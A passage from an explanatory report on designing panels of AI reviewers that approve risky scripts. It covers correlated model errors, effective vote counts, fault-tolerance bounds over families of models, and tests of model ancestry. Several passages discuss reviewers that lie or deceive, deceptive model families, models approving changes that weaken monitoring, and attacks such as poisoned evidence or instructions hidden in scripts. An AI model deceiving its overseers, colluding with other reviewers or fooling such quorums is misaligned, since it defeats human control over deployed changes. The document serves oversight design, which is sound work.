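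Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 scripts and each gets 900 right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 810 and both wrong on 10, so they would agree on 820. If they actually agree on 910, CAPA is (0.91−0.82)/(1−0.82), or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 55 scripts instead of 10.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

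Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models, most of them newer, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The strongest models gave the most similar answers, and the answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were more similar to those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the study measured raw agreement, which counts shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes, so part of this similarity comes from the strongest models all being right.

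Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. They had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

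The choice of coding agent therefore matters as well as the choice of reviewers. If the agent overlooks a destructive line while writing a script, reviewers that resemble it are more likely to overlook the line too.

### Models from different families

Mixing model families reduces the overlap in errors, sometimes only slightly. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online products. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mixed set of questions and on a harder one. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors. The correlation is 0 if they err together only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases.

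| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On questions that ask for rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, and no clear increase when the models come from the same family. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

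### What ten correlated votes are worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts these correlations into an *effective number of votes*. If *n* votes have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average fluctuates. If each vote has variance σ², the average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m, and the average of n votes with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

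With ten votes and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective number of independent votes is 10/(1+9×0.5), or about 1.8. With a hundred votes it is 1.98, and adding more votes can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth 2.18 independent votes. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member alone was 71.8% accurate. Even when unanimous, the judges were wrong about one time in eleven. The task is partly subjective, since the correct answer was whatever most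 of 100 people had chosen.

Shared errors reduce the number of independent votes in other panels by a similar share. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5. Two judges in the latter study differed only in their random training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

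The effective number describes how much the average vote fluctuates over ordinary cases. It can't serve as the panel size n in n > 3f, because that bound concerns how many members could fail in the worst case.

### One correlation, two different risks

The effective number also relies on pairwise correlations, which, as He and Yu warned, do not reveal how often many reviewers fail at once. Which of two panels is safer can even depend on the voting rule. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 100 of 1,000 bad scripts, and each pair has 55 of these mistakes in common. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.5, and the three votes are worth 1.5. Both panels in this table fit that description:

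| Reviewers who approve the bad script | Scripts, panel 1 | Scripts, panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 855 |
| Exactly one | 135 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 135 |
| All three | 55 | 10 |

If a script needs all three votes to run, panel 1 lets 55 bad scripts run and panel 2 lets 10. If it needs only two votes, panel 1 still lets 55 run, but panel 2 lets 145 run, more than the 100 a single reviewer would approve.

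Chen proves that error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often every model fails at once. In Chen's test of 67 models from 21 providers, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A common statistical model, fitted to the correlations between all the pairs, predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

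Some of these universal failures may come from flaws in the test. Manrique and colleagues found that some of their hardest questions concerned a document the models had not received, and that one answer option contradicted itself. Genuine failures would raise e, the limit on mistaken approvals. He and Yu's method for estimating e would include them because it counts the mistaken reviewers on each case instead of comparing reviewers in pairs.

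### Can a panel beat its best member?

When models in the Colombian-law test got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or authoritative sources, since consensus did not provide it.

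Shared mistakes are only part of the explanation, because the vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 0.577, as much weight as the strongest. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average. Voting would therefore have helped a designer who did not know which model was best, but a designer with enough labelled cases could have found the best model and used it alone.

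A vote can also go wrong because too many of the models come from one family. Five of Bugaud's 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best single model was right but the panel outvoted it. Giving each family one vote produced the right answer on about a quarter of these questions but caused new errors on easier ones, because weak families gained influence. Weighting these family votes by accuracy raised the panel's overall accuracy from 86.7% to 87.2%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model.

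Mixed panels have also beaten single models in other studies. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, even though its 21 votes were worth only 2.6. Chen found that a mixed group did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports that a team of five small models outperformed its members at rough numerical estimation, but that mixed teams did no better than their strongest member on maths and knowledge questions.

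Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) explain in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that the most accurate models don't always make the best panel, because their errors can overlap. Choosing the most accurate models would be optimal if errors were independent, but when they overlap, a weaker model can contribute more than a stronger one if it fails on different cases. On three datasets, choosing models by how much new information each one added worked better than choosing them by accuracy.

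They also calculated the lowest error rate that voting could reach with an unlimited number of equally accurate models. They assumed that each answer depends partly on a hidden factor that all the models share, such as the difficulty of the question. If each model is 90% accurate and the correlation in this hidden factor is 0.5, voting can reduce the error rate from 10% to 3.5%, but adding more models of this kind can't reduce it further.

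Voting works best when the models that are wrong give different answers. Suppose ten models predict how many restore points a script will leave. If four give the correct number and the other six each give a different wrong one, the correct number wins even though most of the models are wrong. If the six had all given the same wrong number, that number would have won six to four. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that as more copies of one model vote, the result settles on the answer that model gives most often, so extra votes help only when that answer is correct.

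When reviewers can only vote "safe" or "unsafe", all those that are wrong about a script cast the same vote, even if their mistakes are unrelated. A designer could instead ask each reviewer to list the files that the script will delete, and require several identical lists before the script runs. Reviewers that make unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong list, but reviewers that all misread the folder name "active" in the same way still could.

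Another approach is to compare the reviewers' reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model examine where the agents' arguments diverged. On a set of school maths problems, this recovered the right answer in 65% of the cases where only a minority had found it. In an oversight quorum, though, a lying reviewer may persuade the model that weighs the arguments, which is the risk Wolf and colleagues demonstrated.

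### Shared mistakes and shared deception

All these studies measured honest errors. None tested whether models that know the right answer would deliberately give the same wrong one, so the results apply to f, the limit on liars, only by analogy. They are more relevant to e and u, the limits on honest mistakes, although a designer would still have to measure those mistakes on the kind of case the panel handles.

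The overlap between two models' mistakes in subjects such as law and maths could understate or overstate how often they would fail together as overseers. Two models might make different mistakes in those subjects but both tend to approve changes that weaken monitoring, because their developers rewarded similar behaviour in training. Two other models might make nearly identical mistakes but differ in honesty, because an attacker had tampered with only one of them.

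A deceptive model also has little reason to lie about Colombian law. To find out how often models deceive on the same cases, researchers would need cases in which deception benefits the models. One example is the test in which versions of o3 could break a promise to finish a task, but researchers would have to run such tests on models from several developers and compare which cases each model fails.

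## How should replicas that could fail together be counted?

A panel built to tolerate "at most f faulty replicas" must tolerate the failure of any f of them. This suits replicas that fail independently, but not copies of one model. Suppose A, B and C are copies of one model and D comes from another company. The designer expects that either the three copies or D may be faulty. Setting f to 1 does not cover the copies failing together. Setting f to 3 does, but the 3f+1 formula then requires ten replicas, partly to guard against combinations such as A, B and D that the designer has no reason to expect.

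Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, studied players who want to compute a joint result but trust neither each other nor any outside party. They replaced the number f with an *adversary structure*, a list of the sets of players that an adversary might corrupt. The adversary may corrupt the players in one of these sets. Every subset of a listed set also counts as listed, so a designer only needs to write down the sets that aren't contained in another. If corrupted players may do anything, perfectly secure computation is possible exactly when no three listed sets together include every player.

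Byzantine agreement depends on the same condition. In *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models*, Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring credit Fitzi and Maurer with proving that agreement is possible in a synchronous system if and only if no three listed sets cover all the members.

Junqueira and Marzullo (2003), in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, reached this condition by considering ordinary accidents, such as a power cut that stops every computer in a room. They describe a system by its *cores*. A core is a minimal set of machines that are very unlikely to all fail, so at least one machine in each core should keep working. Warns and colleagues show that cores and adversary structures can express the same assumptions, so a designer can use whichever is more convenient.

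### Three sets, two sets or one

If three of the listed sets together cover the whole panel, no protocol without signatures can work. Assigning each replica to one of the sets that contain it splits the panel into three groups, any one of which may consist entirely of liars. The simulation argument that rules out panels of 3f members then applies here too.

Junqueira and Marzullo give an algorithm that works when no three listed sets cover the panel. Members pass reports around as in OM(m), but a different rule replaces the majority vote. A member accepts a value if everyone in the overlap of two groups reports it, each group formed by removing one of the largest listed sets from the panel. The overlap always contains an honest member, because if it could consist entirely of liars, it would be contained in a third listed set, and the three sets would cover the panel.

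The familiar 3f+1 bound is the special case in which the list contains every set of f replicas. Three such sets include at most 3f replicas, so they can cover any panel of 3f or fewer but not a panel of 3f+1.

The required condition is weaker when a trusted server counts the votes. Suppose honest reviewers always judge correctly, and the deployment server approves a change unless all the "safe" votes for it could have come from one listed set of replicas that could fail together.

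- If the change is bad, only liars vote "safe". They all belong to one listed set, so the server blocks the change.
- If the change is good, everyone outside one listed set votes "safe". The server approves the change unless a second listed set contains all of those voters, and in that case the two sets would cover the panel.

The rule therefore prevents both errors if no two listed sets together cover the whole panel. If two sets do cover it, no rule can prevent both errors. Suppose everyone in one set votes "safe" and everyone else votes "unsafe". The "safe" votes could be false votes for a bad change, or the "unsafe" votes could be false votes against a good one, and the server receives the same votes in both cases.

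With a veto, a bad change gets through only if every reviewer is faulty, so it is enough that no single listed set contains the whole panel. The three results form one family:

| What the panel must do | Condition on the fault list | Smallest panel if any f replicas may be faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agree without signatures or a trusted counter | No three sets cover everyone | 3f+1 |
| Prevent wrong approvals and wrong blocks, with a trusted counter | No two sets cover everyone | 2f+1 |
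| Prevent wrong approvals only, with a trusted counter and vetoes | No single set covers everyone | f+1 |

### Panels made of model families

If nine replicas form three families of three and any one family may be faulty, agreement without signatures is impossible because the three families together include every replica. A trusted server can still count the votes because any two families leave out the third. It can approve a change when at least two families have voted "safe".

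Now take ten replicas, of which A1 to A7 are copies of one model and B, C and D come from three other companies. Again, any one family may be faulty, so there may be seven liars. The 3f+1 formula would require 22 replicas. But no three of the four families cover the panel, so agreement is possible. One way to reach it is to let A1 represent its family:

1. Each replica sends its vote to A1, B, C and D.
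2. These four use OM(1) to tell one another what they received, then take the majority, with "unsafe" as the result of a tie.
3. Each of the four sends the result to all ten replicas, which adopt the value that at least three of them report.

At most one of A1, B, C and D is faulty, whichever family fails, so the honest replicas all end up with the same list of votes. They must then count families instead of replicas. If A1 to A7 all vote "safe" on a bad change, they have seven votes out of ten but the support of only one family. No threshold on the number of replica votes would work, because it would have to be higher than seven to stop the copies from approving a bad change, but no higher than three to stop them from blocking a good one.

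If the panel has only two families and either may be faulty, a trusted counter cannot prevent both errors. The panel can then use only a veto, whether each family has one member or fifty. If one cause could make every replica faulty, the list contains the whole panel and even a veto fails.

Adding another copy to a family therefore doesn't help the panel tolerate that family's failure. In the panel of ten, the designer could remove A2 to A7 without losing protection against a faulty family, but removing D would make agreement impossible. In the panel of nine, adding a tenth replica from an existing family would change nothing, but adding one from a fourth, independent family would make agreement possible.

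Extra copies can still protect against failures that affect one replica at a time. Suppose that one family may be faulty and that an attacker may also have stolen the key of one replica in another family. If there are three families of one or two replicas each, two possible sets of compromised replicas can together cover the whole panel, so a trusted counter fails. If each family has three replicas, two such sets cover at most eight of the nine, and a majority of five votes is safe.

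The sets don't have to be families. In an example from Junqueira and Marzullo, any two of machines A, B and C may fail together, but D and E are more dependable, and each fails only when all the others work. Covering A, B and C takes two of the listed sets, and a third can add only D or E, so three sets can't cover all five machines. Agreement is therefore possible with five machines, whereas 3f+1 with f = 2 would require seven.

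### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

No designer can rule out every combination of failures, so a fault list depends on how much risk the designer will accept. Junqueira and Marzullo choose a reliability target and leave a group of machines off the list when the chance that all of them fail is below the target. In a simple version, they give each machine a colour, where machines of the same colour tend to fail together and machines of different colours fail independently.

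Suppose each model family has a 5% chance of being deceptive, independently of the others. The probability that two given families are both deceptive is 0.25%, and for three it is 0.0125%. A designer who ignores sets with a probability below 1% needs to list only single families, so agreement requires four families. If the designer lowers that threshold to 0.1%, the list must also include every pair. Agreement then requires seven families, or five with a trusted counter, and a veto requires three.

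This test applies to each set separately, but sets that are each unlikely can have a high combined probability. With seven families, the chance that some three or more are deceptive is about 0.4%, four times the 0.1% limit. The designer should therefore also check the total probability of all the sets left off the list. A common cause with a 1% chance of making every family deceptive would put the whole panel on the stricter designer's list, and none of the conditions could then hold.

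Determining which sets of replicas could fail together is much harder than checking a finished list of those sets. The check is easy for panels of the usual size, since even thirteen replicas have only 8,192 possible subsets.

### Which replicas share a cause?

Real replicas can share several things at once, so their failure groups overlap. Suppose A, B, C and D come from four developers, and the designer then discovers further connections between them. Each row of this table adds a set to those above it:

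| What the designer learns | Set added to the list | Unsigned agreement | Trusted counter | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's model may be faulty | A, B, C and D separately | Possible | Works | Works |
| A and B run on one host | A and B | Impossible | Works | Works |
| C and D use one search tool | C and D | Impossible | Fails | Works |
| All four read evidence that an attacker can alter | A, B, C and D | Impossible | Fails | Fails |

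The designer controls many of these connections and can find them by inspection. Engineers already do this with *fault trees*, which start from an unwanted event and work back through the failures that could cause it. For a false approval, the branches would include faults in the hosts, signing keys, prompts, tools and sources of evidence. According to He and Yu, shared evidence can matter more than differences between models, because an outdated snapshot or a poisoned document can mislead reviewers that would otherwise reason differently.

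Some dependencies run in only one direction. Warns and colleagues describe clients that download and run code from a server. An attacker who takes over the server can take over the clients, but taking over a client doesn't give control of the server. Models fine-tuned from a common base depend on it in a similar way. A flaw in the base may pass to all of them, while a flaw introduced during one model's fine-tuning stays in that model. A designer should list all the fine-tuned models as a group that could fail together from a flaw in the base, and list each model separately for flaws from its own fine-tuning.

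Researchers have developed tests for a model's ancestry, which may be undisclosed. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares two models' weights to produce a score that separates a model's modified descendants, including fine-tuned and compressed versions, from models that other developers trained independently. The score also classes *distilled* models, which learn by imitating another model's outputs, as unrelated to that model. A distilled model could still copy the other's blind spots without inheriting any of its weights. The test also requires access to the weights, which companies that sell models through an online service usually keep secret.

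Other tests need only a model's outputs or predictions. *Stemma* (2026) checks whether two models share an origin by sorting their answers into a fixed set of decisions and comparing the patterns. *TokenPrint* (2026) runs each model 250 times and maps the similarities between models, which can suggest pairs to test separately for whether one model was the other's teacher. The evidence is often weaker than a similarity score suggests. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that most existing tests have no rigorous statistical guarantee, because they use thresholds chosen by experiment or pick the most similar candidate.

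Even a perfect ancestry test would not settle whether two replicas could fail together. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test of whether a model is statistically independent of another model's training run. The test relies on the random order of the training examples, because later examples leave stronger traces. Two developers could train on the same documents in different random orders. The test should then find their models independent, although both might have learned the same falsehood from those documents.

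Evidence of common ancestry is therefore a good reason to put two models in one group, but a lack of such evidence is a poor reason to separate them. He and Yu list other things that models from different companies may share, including training data, benchmarks, post-training methods, software libraries and commercial incentives. Customers can rarely inspect these, so He and Yu recommend allowing for shared errors instead of assuming independence.

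### Testing a grouping

A designer can also look for groups in the models' mistakes. Bugaud ran a clustering program on the errors of 17 models without specifying which models were related. The program's eight groups only partly matched the eight real families, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some models were hard to tell apart from members of other families. Clustering always produces groups, and placing two models in different groups doesn't show that they fail independently, since errors in this study remained correlated across families.

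He and Yu propose a more direct experiment, which they have not yet run. The designer changes one thing at a time, such as the model, prompt, provider, search source or tools, and measures whether the largest group of reviewers that approve the same bad change shrinks. If new prompts leave that group as large as before, they haven't created separate failure groups. The experiment should also include attacks on suspected common causes, such as poisoned evidence, an instruction hidden in the script, and traps aimed at one model family.

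If an experiment shows that a trap affects every Qwen model on a panel and no Claude model, the designer can treat the two families as separate groups for that trap. The result doesn't establish that they are separate for deception or for an untested trap. The designer must still argue that the remaining causes of shared failure are unlikely enough to leave off the list.

### People and plain software

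An engineer doesn't share weights with any model, so a human reviewer is an attractive candidate for a separate group. In the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues, the models agreed with one another more than with the researchers, which is some indirect evidence for this. But the researchers had not seen the models' answers, and an engineer who first reads three confident explanations of why a script is safe may repeat the models' mistake.

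To keep the engineer in a separate group, the designer should collect the engineer's verdict before showing them any of the models' verdicts, and supply evidence from a source the models can't alter. If the engineer and the models all read the same false backup catalogue, they belong in the same failure group for that cause. Nobody appears to have measured how often human and AI reviewers approve the same dangerous changes. An engineer also can't review nearly as many cases as a model, so the separate group may exist only for the most serious ones.

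A plain program can be a stronger addition when the question is precise. He and Yu regard a deterministic check or an executable test as the best basis for judging a change. A program that counts the remaining restore points has no training data, and an argument in the script's comments can't change its count. It can still fail for the same reason as the models if it reads the same outdated catalogue or if one of them wrote its code.

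Such a check also tests only one property. A script may leave enough restore points and still expose customers' passwords, so the designer shouldn't count a successful check as a vote that the whole script is safe. The designer can instead give the check a veto. A script that would delete the last restore point then can't run even if every model approves it, provided that the check and its data are sound.

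### The cost of weaker but more different models

A designer who needs more groups may have to include weaker models. According to He and Yu, these models may lack the tools or knowledge a case requires, or be unable to handle its long documents, which makes more of their votes unusable. More varied panels also cost more, take longer, and reveal sensitive information to more companies. Some legal rules may exclude a useful model because of where its provider operates.

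Voting by family can also reduce accuracy. On a test of reading text in images, Bugaud's accuracy-weighted family votes scored 0.6 percentage points below ordinary weighted voting. The method reduced the influence of the largest family, which also had the most valuable skill at reading text.

Weaker models may be worth including if their mistakes are independent enough. Suppose a strong model misses 2% of bad scripts, and three copies of it always miss the same ones, so a panel of the three also misses 2%. Now replace two copies with weaker models from different families, each of which misses 10%, and assume that all three models' mistakes are independent. If a script needs two "safe" votes to pass, the mixed panel misses only about 1.4%. It does better than the three copies as long as the weaker models each miss less than 12.5%. If the models' mistakes overlap, as they usually do, that limit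 will normally be lower.

The mixed panel's advantage is larger when a model lies. If the strong model approves every bad script, a panel of three copies of it approves them all. On the mixed panel, a bad script then runs if either of the weaker models misses it, so 19% of bad scripts run. The covering condition gives full protection against one faulty family only if the honest reviewers never err. If the two weaker models were replaced by strong models from independent families, each missing 2% of bad scripts, about 4% would run.
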